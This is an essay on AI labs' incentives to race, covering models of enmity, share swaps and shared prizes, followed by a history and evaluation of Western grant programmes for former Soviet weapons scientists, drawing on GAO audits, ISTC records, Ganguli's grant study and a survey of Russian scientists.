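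A subsidy for safety research does not change what a lab gains by beating its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that rivalry as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. When *µ* is high, winning depends more on capability than on skimping on safety.

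A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The *enmity*, *e*, is what a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*, and each unit of that chance is worth *se*. The team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, so the reduction also raises the risk of disaster by *x*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

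With two teams, *µ* = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. At an enmity of 0.75 the chance falls to 33 percent, and at 0.5 to zero. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects.

Later models differ on whether more teams make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. But in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and additional ones make everybody less reckless. The models therefore give no firm reason to expect that merging two labs among many would help.

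They also differ on whether labs should know more about each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and to 42 percent when both teams know both, because a leader who sees a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

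Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time. They race if the danger is low and can hold each other to a safe pace if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. For labs that watch each other for years, this model is a better guide than the earlier one, in which teams choose once and never respond, and it supports openness about internal capabilities.

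### Owning part of a rival's success

Two labs could lower their enmity by exchanging shares, even if their attitudes toward each other stayed the same. If each gives the other a fraction *k* of its prize, a lab receives 1 − *k* when it wins and *k* when its rival wins, so the rival's success is worth *k*/(1 − *k*) times as much to it as its own. In the notation of the race model, enmity falls from 1 to (1 − 2*k*)/(1 − *k*). A swap of 20 percent would reduce enmity to 0.75 and, in the two-team case above, cut the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 33 percent. A swap of one-third would reduce enmity to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to zero.

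A simpler example shows where the incentive comes from. Two labs compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, whoever wins. If one lab rushes, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent and the chance of disaster rises to 20 percent. Its expected prize is 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 if it is careful and 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48 if it rushes, so it rushes. It gains 3, but its rival's expected prize drops from 45 to 32.

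After a swap, the hasty lab bears part of the rival's loss. Care is still worth 45 because the labs have equal chances and exchange equal shares. Haste is worth 80 × (0.6(1 − *k*) + 0.4*k*), or 48 − 16*k*. Care is therefore better once *k* exceeds 18.75 percent.

This assumes the other lab is careful. Suppose that if both rush, each lab's chance of winning returns to 50 percent and the risk of disaster rises to 30 percent. Without a swap, a lab facing a hasty rival gets 35 by rushing and 32 by being careful, so both rush and get 35 each instead of the 45 they would get if both were careful. With a swap, a careful lab facing a hasty rival gets 32 + 16*k*, while rushing still gets it 35, so the threshold is again 18.75 percent. Above it, each lab does better by being careful whatever the other does.

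A one-way holding changes only the holder's incentives. A lab that owns a fraction *k* of its rival and gives up nothing in return gets 45 + 45*k* from care and 48 + 32*k* from haste, so it needs a stake of about 23 percent before care is the better choice. The rival's owners keep a smaller share of its prize whether it is careful or hasty, and have the same reason to rush as before. Google, which builds competing models, has a one-way stake in Anthropic.

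Sharing the prize also has a large effect in a fuller model of the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much computing to spend on capability research. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The racing labs spend half their computing on research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 49 percent when the contested prize is halved, as it would be if the labs shared half of it equally. It falls to 12 percent if speed has no effect on who wins, and to 6 percent if all three labs are under the same speed limit.

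Gan assumes both the 75 percent risk and the labs' 50 percent research share, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. If the assumed risk is 25 percent instead, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common limit, down from 65 percent. The rest of the gap arises because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

Adding safety work lowers the risk less if the contest between labs is left unchanged. In the model, when every lab raises the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same share of safety work under a common limit. An offer that moves staff into safety but leaves their lab's reward for speed intact could lose part of its benefit because the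 lab may respond with more capability research.

### Private ambitions, outsiders and optimists

A share swap lets labs share only the gains that go to shareholders. Suppose winning also brings a lab's leaders a private benefit worth 50 to them, such as control over the technology, which they would lose in a disaster. This benefit adds 1.5 more to the value of haste than to the value of care, so the swap has to exceed 28 percent to make care the better choice. If the benefit survives a disaster, as the fame of being first might, the swap has to exceed 50 percent, which means each lab would own more of its rival than of itself. At Anthropic, an exchange of ordinary stock would not affect the founders' special share, so it would not change their private motive to win.

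A lab that is behind also needs a larger share. Suppose its chance of winning is 20 percent with care and 30 percent with haste. Care is worth 18 and haste 24, because the lab has less to lose in a disaster. Only a swap above 27 percent makes it careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of human players in a short race, is consistent with this. Players' choices varied with their position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and how the first round had gone. The evidence is modest because these patterns came from exploratory analysis and the players risked only their own losses, not a shared disaster.

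A third lab that stays outside the swap raises the threshold for the other two and still has reason to rush. Suppose three careful labs each have a one-third chance of winning, and a lab that rushes gains 6.7 percentage points, taken equally from the other two, and adds 10 points to the risk of disaster. If two of the labs swap shares, a partner that rushes takes only half of its gain from the other partner, so the threshold rises to 25 percent. The outsider still gets 32 from rushing and 30 from being careful, so it rushes. The risk of disaster is 20 percent if only the outsider rushes, compared with 40 percent if all three rush and 10 percent if none do.

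Other models are less encouraging about partial agreements. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace that a common limit would set, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common limit would bring. In Polborn's model, only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last, so a swap that left that player out would achieve nothing. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm's credible commitment to move slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

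Labs may also disagree about the danger. If one lab believes haste would raise the risk of disaster only from 10 to 12 percent, it will choose care only if the swap exceeds 44 percent. A lab that sees no added risk gains from haste until the swap reaches 50 percent, when its owners no longer care who wins. Smaller swaps therefore work best between the labs that need them least, those that already take the risk seriously.

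Even labs that care about a disaster may ignore it when deciding whether to race. In Tan's model, as Kapelko restates it, a lab suffers the disaster whether it leads or follows, so the loss doesn't affect which it chooses. Suppose a launch costs 10 and is safe half the time. With no sharing, labs race once the prize is worth 20. If the follower receives a quarter of the prize, they race only once it is worth 40. But if a disaster would also cost each lab 100, the leader, still sharing a quarter, does not break even until the prize is worth 160. Between 40 and 160, the labs still race even though the leader should expect to lose money.

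Complete sharing would end the rivalry between labs, but it would not make them count harm to anyone else. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. Competition can make firms release products too early, or wait too long while rivals test the market. Joint ownership removes both distortions by definition, since joint profit is the benchmark. But if haste also raised the prize in the share-swap example from 100 to 115 by bringing it forward, two labs with fully pooled profits would together get 92 from haste and 90 from care. They would rush and double the risk of disaster, because they would not count the public's losses.

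## Records and audits of the centres that employed Soviet weapons scientists

In the models of subsidies and share swaps, the modeller decides what each researcher or lab would do without the payment, so the models can produce clear results. Governments that pay real scientists have to guess what those scientists would otherwise do. In the 1990s the United States, Japan and European countries began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. These governments kept careful records of whom they paid and for how many days, but knew much less about what the scientists did on other days or would have done without the money.

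### Weapons scientists without wages

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that developed and produced weapons of mass destruction. When it collapsed in 1991, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked in them, according to estimates in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

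State funding then fell so far that many institutes left their staff unpaid for months. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) puts a mid-level researcher's pay at about $100 a month. The director of the Ioffe Institute, a physics centre in St Petersburg, told the council's committee that his budget was worth about 5 percent of its 1991 level. Salaries' share of spending had risen from 25 to 65 percent, while the share for research and equipment had fallen from at least 40 percent to at most 7 percent.

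Western governments feared that scientists in this position would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists. The National Research Council warned of the damage that even one or two people could do if they acted like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Two science centres and two Energy Department programmes

Germany proposed an international fund for weapons scientists in 1991. A year later the United States, Russia, the European Community and Japan agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which would pay weapons scientists to work on peaceful projects. Russian legislators objected that foreign staff with diplomatic immunity could spy, and that audits would let outsiders into secret sites. They never ratified the agreement. After President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in late 1993, the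 four parties signed a protocol that allowed the centre to open without ratification, and it began work in March 1994. A sister centre in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, funded its first projects in 1995.

The US Department of Energy ran two programmes of its own. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which began in 1994, also paid scientists for civilian research, but its longer-term aim was to move them into private-sector jobs. It later required every project to have an American company as a partner. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, tried to create civilian jobs in the closed cities where Russia's nuclear weapons workers lived, but it did not pay scientists directly. It ended in 2006, when the agreement between the US and Russian governments expired.

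The ISTC was the largest of the four. By the end of 2007 it had funded 2,600 projects worth $786 million, according to its *Annual Report 2007*. That year it paid $39.6 million to 19,916 people, or about $2,000 each.

### One project from proposal to audit

*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) describes the path of a typical ISTC project. It might start at the institute in Sarov, the closed city where Soviet scientists designed their first nuclear bomb. One team there worked on using a laser to detect gas pipeline leaks.

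The team first sent its proposal to the Russian government, with the names and specialities of all participants. The government had to approve the project and certify that the senior scientists had worked on weapons. This gave Russia a veto over whom the programme could reach. As of 2001, four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal.

The ISTC then checked the proposal and sent it to the governments on its board. In Washington, officials checked it against US foreign policy, scientists judged its technical merit, and another group looked for military uses. The reviewers turned down a plan for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. The United States would normally pay the full cost only if senior weapons scientists made up at least half of the team. Money was also short.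 Before one board meeting in 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 that met its criteria and funded 31.

Once the board had approved a project, the team and the centre's staff agreed on a detailed work plan. Scientists kept timesheets, and their institute sent in financial and technical reports every quarter. After checking the financial reports, the centre paid each person tax-free through a personal bank account. The institute received no more than 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, while the average worker earned about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months.

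Staff from the centre visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in private and compared timesheets with the financial reports. Auditors from the US Defense Department carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. They found that some scientists had billed for the hours in the work plan instead of the hours they had worked, though most of these scientists said they had worked longer than they claimed. In the worst violation officials found in Ukraine, a scientist charged for time he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. Institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which gave them time to hide larger problems.

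GAO examined 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the centres were following these procedures. There is little reason to doubt that most of the money reached the people it was meant for, or that they did the research.

### What the early evaluations counted as success

For the National Research Council's 1996 assessment, a committee visited 13 institutes that took part in ISTC projects and met about 100 scientists. By then the ISTC had paid part of the salaries of about 12,500 people. The committee concluded that the centre had achieved its main objective of giving weapons scientists other work, and the Council recommended that the United States keep funding it until at least 2003. The committee was less impressed by efforts to connect research with customers, and many scientists still assumed that people ought to buy a product simply because scientists had made it.

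The committee's method could show that the grants were welcome and the research worthwhile. It was poorly suited to measuring whether the grants had prevented anyone from selling secrets, because the committee heard mainly from people and institutes that the ISTC supported. Sarov and the other nuclear design laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, received the most grants, and their scientists knew some of the most dangerous secrets. But some of Sarov's scientists might have stayed without a grant. The committee observed that Sarov's remoteness and the state's tight control on movement made them harder to lure away.

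Only 7 percent of the scientists on ISTC grants had a background in biological or chemical weapons, which the committee thought too few for the size of the threat. According to GAO's *Biological Weapons*, American officials later said that Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to get expertise from former Soviet biological weapons institutes.

Alessi and Lehman were more enthusiastic. They reported that the ISTC had supported 21,000 scientists and engineers, more than the combined number of scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore, two American nuclear weapons laboratories. They thought the centre had worked as a safety valve, although they accepted that some scientists might still leave for troublesome countries. They were not neutral observers, since Lehman chaired the ISTC's governing board by 2007.

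The White House budget office's 2004 assessment, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, covered all of the State Department's work with weapons scientists, including its share of the two centres. It rated the programme "Moderately Effective", with scores of 100 percent for both purpose and planning, 80 percent for management and 60 percent for results. The results score was lowest partly because the department had not shown that it was becoming more efficient and needed to do more to track whether scientists remained in peaceful work. The assessment also cited a survey in which 20 percent of 602 Russian scientists said they would consider a year's work in Iraq, Iran, Syria or North Korea. This suggested that the danger persisted, but a single percentage is not enough to tell whether the grants had reduced it.

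### The audit that checked who got paid

By 2007 the Energy Department had spent about $309 million on IPP. It reported that the programme had paid more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. GAO audited both claims in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

The auditors selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects and obtained usable payment records for 97 of them. Of the 6,453 people paid on those 97 projects, 3,472 (54 percent) had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments. The department's guidance required at least 60 percent of each team to have relevant experience from before 1991, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. One project's original proposal named 27 people, but the programme eventually paid 152.

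The department replied that its financial records for all projects showed the opposite: most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. GAO could not verify this and doubted that the department could have analysed all those records in the time it took to respond.

The 54 percent is not a reliable estimate for the whole programme. The auditors chose their sample by judgement, not at random, and said that its results could not be generalised. Participants also declared their own backgrounds, so some who did not claim weapons experience may still have had it. Officials said that participants on one project had been told not to discuss their weapons work, although GAO found that the project's leader and others had been free to declare it on their payment forms.

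At least 972 participants, or 15 percent, were born in 1970 or later and were probably too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons. The department replied that its rules allowed younger scientists and that projects sometimes needed them to succeed.

The job figures were even less reliable, because the department relied on surveys of companies and institutes and did not check the answers. An official at one large company had estimated its number of jobs by dividing what the company spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by an average engineer's salary. Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, so their holders might still have been working at a weapons institute. Another 510 came from a project on thorium fuel for nuclear reactors. A separate Energy Department contract had supported more than 400 of those jobs, and by the time of the audit no more than 12 people were still doing related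 work.

GAO and the department also disagreed about 350 jobs reported at a nuclear research institute near Moscow. The institute's officials told GAO that no more than 160 people had worked there on the commercial projects, most of them part-time. The department complained that GAO had turned down an offer of further documents about partner institutes, and said it had since confirmed the original figure. GAO replied that the institute's officials were not the source of that figure and could not substantiate it, and that the department had not shared its new evidence.

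Even if all 2,790 jobs had been real and lasting, the programme would have spent about $111,000 per job. That figure includes some money for short-term research as well as for creating jobs, but it was a large sum in countries where the average worker had earned $2 to $4 a day a few years earlier.

### Part-time grants at institutes that still made weapons

Few scientists left their institutes when they accepted a grant. GAO found that 6,544 senior scientists worked on US-funded projects at the two centres in 2000. Three-quarters of them worked on the projects for 100 days or less, and only 207 for 200 days or more. The average was about 70 days, estimated from the midpoint of each band in the data, which is less than a third of the 220 days that counted as full-time. The project agreements did not forbid scientists to spend the rest of the year on research for their institutes, including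 nuclear weapons research in Russia. The agreements also did not give auditors access to records of that other work. The State Department replied that it would be impractical to track scientists when they were not working for the centres, though it stayed in touch with some of them.

GAO had raised the problem as early as 1995. According to the National Research Council, ISTC officials answered that they aimed to offer scientists other work so that fewer would be tempted to sell what they knew, and had never aimed to end all weapons research in the former Soviet Union. The council's committee found no evidence that ISTC money had supported military work. It even thought half-time support desirable, since a scientist with a part-time grant still gained income and foreign contacts.

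That answers the charge that institutes diverted the grants, but a grant can support weapons work without being diverted. Suppose an institute owes a weapons designer $1,200 a year but often fails to pay. The ISTC offers the designer $2,100 for 100 days of civilian research, which leaves 120 working days for weapons. If the designer would have stayed anyway, the institute loses 100 days of weapons work. If the designer would otherwise have left for a bank job, the institute keeps 120 days of weapons work that it would have lost. So the more scientists the grants kept from leaving, the more they helped the institutes.

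Paying individuals directly did not solve this, because an institute's director could take a grant-holder's regular salary and give it to someone else. The National Research Council noted that directors might do this to keep pay roughly equal.

The trade could still be worthwhile for the United States. Russia already had a vast nuclear arsenal, so an extra 120 days of work on it mattered less than one designer moving to Iran. This reasoning would not apply to a fund that paid AI researchers for part of their time and left them at their labs, because the fund would be aiming to reduce the work done at those labs.

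According to a summary in Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, GAO found in 1999 that some scientists in the Energy Department's programme were still helping weapons programmes, and that 63 percent of the funding had stayed in the United States. Congress then limited American laboratories to 35 percent of the funding and barred payments to people working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. As GAO describes it, the ban did not mention people working on nuclear weapons.

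By 2007 the concern had shifted to recruitment. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said IPP money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Bellona (2008) reported that John Dingell, who chaired a US House committee, asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists. The Energy Department replied that only one of the institutes GAO had visited still did weapons work. GAO said that more than one had told its auditors they still did such work, and that the department could not verify everything these institutes were doing.

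Arnaudo reports in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some institutes in the programme also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. A State Department official conceded at a hearing, covered in UPI's *Proliferation program effective*, that one could argue a dollar given to Russia frees a dollar for something else. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told UPI that nothing about the programme encouraged Russia to give information to Iran.

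Nobody measured how much weapons work the grants made possible, but their share of each institute's budget gives some idea of where the amount could have been significant. In the mid-1990s the ISTC provided between 10 and 50 percent of the budget at some institutes that the National Research Council's committee visited, which may have helped them stay open. It provided less than 2 percent at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow that would almost certainly have survived without the money.

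### What a count of people can prove

The payment records prove that thousands of scientists accepted grants and that foreigners gained regular contact with once-secret institutes, but they cannot prove that the grants prevented anyone from selling weapons knowledge. Suppose 10,000 scientists take grants and 50 of them would otherwise have gone to work for Iran. The records would show 10,000 people paid whether the programme stopped all 50 or none.

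Perhaps few scientists would have moved to countries of concern without the grants. The Kharkov Institute of Physics and Technology in Ukraine shrank from about 6,500 employees before 1991 to 2,500 in 2007. Many of its young specialists left for countries such as Canada, Germany and Israel, but its managers knew of nobody who had gone to a country of concern. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said they could pay salaries regularly and saw little danger of such moves. Many worried more about losing people to the United States and western Europe. Managers would be reluctant to admit that a colleague had gone to Iran, and conditions in 2007 were much better than in the 1990s. But if the managers were right, the later grants mostly kept scientists from moving to countries where they would have posed little risk.

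A programme's figures also depend on whom it counts. Alessi and Lehman's figure of 21,000 covers scientists and engineers of all kinds whom the ISTC had supported by 1998. GAO reported the same number in 2001, but for senior weapons scientists at both centres. No one knew how many scientists there were in total, so the 9,700 whom US-funded projects had employed by the end of 2000 could have been anywhere from an eighth to a third of them. The State Department thought all the funders together had reached about half, but called its evidence anecdotal.

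The Energy Department based its targets for IPP on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 weapons experts at risk. In 2006 it acknowledged that the number had fallen to about 35,000, but it did not change the targets. A large count was even less informative about the few people who could do the most harm, because it would leave out the four defence ministry institutes that never applied to the ISTC.

The State Department also developed a measure of how many institutes no longer needed its help. It considered whether an institute paid salaries regularly and could attract money from elsewhere. This measure is a better guide than a count of grants to whether scientists still had a financial reason to sell their skills, but an institute could also become solvent by taking on more weapons work.

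### Russia's withdrawal and the move to Kazakhstan

The programmes lost much of their appeal to the Russian government as Russia's economy recovered. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO in 2007 that IPP was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and the country's scientists no longer posed a risk. The State Department had already begun to end support for institutes that could manage without it. The Energy Department, which ran IPP, had no plan for ending it and was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered ready to do without help. The Energy Department had also expanded the programme into Iraq and Libya, which one of its senior officials said was partly to keep the programme relevant.

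In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree confirming that Russia would leave the ISTC. Foreign donors had by then put about $1 billion into the programme, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011). Sergei Kislyak, Russia's ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the centre's creation, told the newspaper that the centre had accomplished its mission. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, suggested that Russia may also have wanted to protect its secrets. Russian and American security services had long feared that scientists who worked together would reveal them, and he thought Russia took that risk more seriously.

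American experts disagreed about what the money had achieved. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said that by supporting weapons institutes the ISTC had probably undone whatever good it did. Ryan replied that Russia's institutes threatened the United States far less than the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea did.

Russia took about five years to leave the centre, so that scientists could finish their projects. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The headquarters moved to Astana, and in December that year a new agreement made Kazakhstan the official host. The centre's later work included nuclear safety projects in Africa and biological security training in Central Asia.

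The Russian government left the ISTC while many individual scientists still wanted its grants. In 2010, the year of Medvedev's decree, the centre awarded $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists, and 342 of its 448 continuing projects were in Russia.

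## What grants changed for Soviet scientists

Two studies provide better evidence than the ISTC's records of what Western money changed. The economist Ina Ganguli compared Soviet scientists who narrowly qualified for a grant with others who narrowly missed one. The security analyst Deborah Yarsike Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked Russian scientists with and without Western grants whether they would consider working in countries such as Iran and North Korea.

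### A year's salary for three papers

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years to support science in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation began with emergency grants of $500, then about a year's salary for a scientist. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) reports that more than 28,000 scientists received grants, so the $500 payments cost roughly $14 million. Unlike the ISTC, the foundation paid basic researchers whether or not they had worked on weapons.

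According to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002), the number of people in Russia's research and development sector fell by more than half between 1990 and 1999. For each scientist who emigrated in 1992 and 1993, about ten took other work inside Russia. Others remained officially employed at an institute but spent most of their time earning money elsewhere.

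Soros wanted to pay people quickly. Only four months passed between the announcement and the payments, which left no time for a normal review, so the foundation used simple criteria. Applicants needed at least three papers in approved journals between 1988 and the announcement in 1993. They also had to certify that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had not worked abroad for more than three months that year, and would spend most of 1993 on research, though nobody checked afterwards whether they did.

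### Two physicists and a publication date

Ganguli looked for people who differed in little except their eligibility for a grant. Comparing everyone who got a grant with everyone who didn't would have been misleading, because productive scientists were more likely to qualify and also more likely to keep publishing, with or without $500.

Two physicists of about the same age, both in Moscow, might each have published two papers in 1992 and one a few years earlier. If the earlier paper came out in 1988, it would count, and the physicist would qualify for a grant with three papers. If it came out in 1987, it would not count, and the physicist would get nothing. Neither could have known at the time that the year would matter. If scientists like the first physicist later publish more than scientists like the second, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a *regression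 discontinuity* design. It requires that the chance of getting a grant jump at the eligibility cutoff while everything else about the scientists changes gradually.

Ganguli avoided the other end of the window because scientists who heard about the rule in early 1993 could have rushed a third paper into print. A buyout needs a cut-off date in the past for the same reason.

Her 2011 draft, also called *Saving Soviet Science*, gives the detailed estimates, though she may have revised some before publication. She matched lists of recipients from the foundation's archive in Budapest to a large database of scientific papers. The scientists closest to the eligibility cutoff were 543 whose first qualifying paper appeared in 1988 and 386 who just missed out, with an equivalent paper in 1987. Scientists in both groups had published about four papers each between 1978 and 1986 and worked in similar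 fields. In the eligible group, 71 percent lived in Russia, compared with 64 percent in the other group.

### What $500 changed

Only 26 percent of the scientists just above the eligibility cutoff appear in the data as recipients, because many who qualified never applied. So do 11 percent of those just below it, which Ganguli attributes to errors in matching names and papers. Eligibility therefore raised the chance of a grant by about 15 percentage points.

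From 1994 to 1997, scientists just above the line published 1.97 papers on average, and those just below it published 1.65. Only about 15 in every 100 scientists got a grant because of which side of the line they were on, so if the grants explain the whole gap of 0.32, each one added about two papers. Ganguli's full estimate, which also uses scientists further from the line, is 1.9 extra papers per grant. That more than doubles the output of scientists just below the line, and her published article reaches the same conclusion.

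The grants also kept people in science, which Ganguli measured by whether they published at least one paper in a given period. Scientists who emigrated but kept publishing therefore count as having stayed. The effect was too small to detect from 1994 to 1997, but large from 1998 to 2002. About half of the scientists just below the cutoff for a grant published something in the later period, and a grant raised the chance by about 40 percentage points. On that estimate, 100 grants kept 40 more scientists publishing, at $1,250 per additional scientist. The Energy Department's IPP programme spent about $111,000 for each job it claimed to have created, although a job is a bigger result than one paper in five years.

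The 40-point estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be below 10 or above 70. If errors in matching scientists to the list of recipients hid some of the difference in who got grants, then eligibility raised the share who got one by more than 15 percentage points, and each grant did less than the estimate implies. The same method also finds that a grant added 41 citations to a scientist's papers from 1994 to 1997, which is hard to believe of $500 when scientists just below the eligibility line averaged five.

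A second calculation does not require knowing who received the money. Ganguli followed the 929 scientists closest to the eligibility cutoff over time and found that those who qualified published about 20 percent more after 1993 than those who did not, whether or not they ever got a grant. This is a cautious estimate of a grant's effect because it includes the many eligible scientists who never applied. It is only marginally significant, but it is in the same direction as the first estimate. Ganguli also repeated her test at a false cutoff, between scientists with three papers and those with four. Both groups qualified, and she found no jump in grants or in later papers. The evidence that the grants helped is therefore good, but the evidence on how much they helped is weaker.

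The benefit lasted surprisingly long for a single payment. The recipients' lead in publications peaked in 1999 and 2000 and had faded by 2005. *History Offers Way Forward for Ukrainian Scientific System* (Ganguli, Rose and colleagues, 2023), an article about how to help Ukrainian researchers, reports that scientists without grants were 40 percent less likely than recipients to be doing research ten years later. However, Ganguli's method can measure this only for scientists near the cutoff for a grant.

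Those scientists were not the elite. In a companion study, *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli found that emigrants tended to be younger and more productive. The foundation separately offered the best applicants, about 2,000 research teams, an extra $1,000 per team. Ganguli compared the team leaders with similar scientists who had slightly lower scores. The leaders published about 8 percent more but were no more likely to stay in science, probably because nearly all of them would have stayed anyway. They were also 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suspects that the money kept them productive enough for foreign universities to want them.

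### Why so little money went so far

Studies of research grants in rich countries usually find small effects. One reason is that rejected applicants can often find money elsewhere. If 90 of every 100 do, grants can change what happens to at most ten of every 100 recipients. Another reason is that extra funding may mostly raise the pay of existing researchers when few other people are able to do the research.

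Neither reason applied to the former Soviet Union in 1993. It had an enormous number of trained scientists and very little money to employ them, and Ganguli concludes that grants have high returns in such conditions. Some of her interviewees had been earning $7 a month. Scientists who missed the grant often had to leave research, and it was hard to return after a few years. The $500 could support a scientist until pay improved or another grant arrived. By 1995 foreign sources were paying for about half of Russia's much-reduced basic research, according to an estimate cited in Dezhina and Graham's paper, so a scientist who stayed in research for those two years had more places to apply.

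The results from Moscow support this explanation. The cost of living was higher there, and scientists had more chances to find another job or funder. Outside Moscow, a grant raised the share of scientists still publishing from 1994 to 1997 by 38 percentage points. In Moscow, Ganguli found no sign that grants kept anyone in science, though her estimates for the city are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. She found that grants reduced emigration from Moscow by 32 points among scientists who kept publishing. That number is hard to take literally, because across all regions only 10 percent of the publishing scientists just below the cutoff for a grant had emigrated.

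*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) recommends similar grants as a cheap way to keep Ukrainian academics in research during the war. The comparison is reasonable because Ukraine also has many trained scientists whose institutions have lost funding. It would be much less reasonable for a field where employers are competing to hire.

Grants paid directly to scientists also weakened their managers. *The Advent of Grants* (Ilin and Belik, 2020), which draws on interviews with Russian academics and writing from the period, notes that some institute heads opposed grants because employees who won them no longer depended on funds the managers controlled. Some scientists had doubts too, and in a 1996 survey 13 percent thought grants turned their colleagues into scroungers. The managers' opposition shows that an employer can resist a payment that suits the researcher, because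 the employer loses control over staff and receives nothing in return.

Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros saw the foundation as a stop-gap and cut it back after about three years, disappointed that other donors had not followed with more permanent support.

### Who would work in Iran or North Korea

Ganguli's results show that grants kept scientists publishing, but not whether any of those scientists would otherwise have helped a foreign weapons programme. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to measure that risk by asking scientists about it. Their survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a 2004 talk by Ball. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied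 without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, and this appears to be the survey that the White House budget office cited. Those who said yes were open to working in their own field in a country where the work might involve weapons, but they had not agreed to build them.

Twenty-five percent of scientists who had never received a Western grant were willing to go, compared with 12 percent of those who had. (Each group was half the sample, so these figures should average 18.5 percent, but Ball gave 21 percent for the whole sample. She may have adjusted the figures or left some people out.) With about 300 people in each group, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

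The survey missed some of the people who mattered most, because Russia's atomic energy ministry, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The researchers surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons, but only some of these scientists had worked on weapons. Those who had were no more or less willing to go than the others.

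### What else could explain the gap

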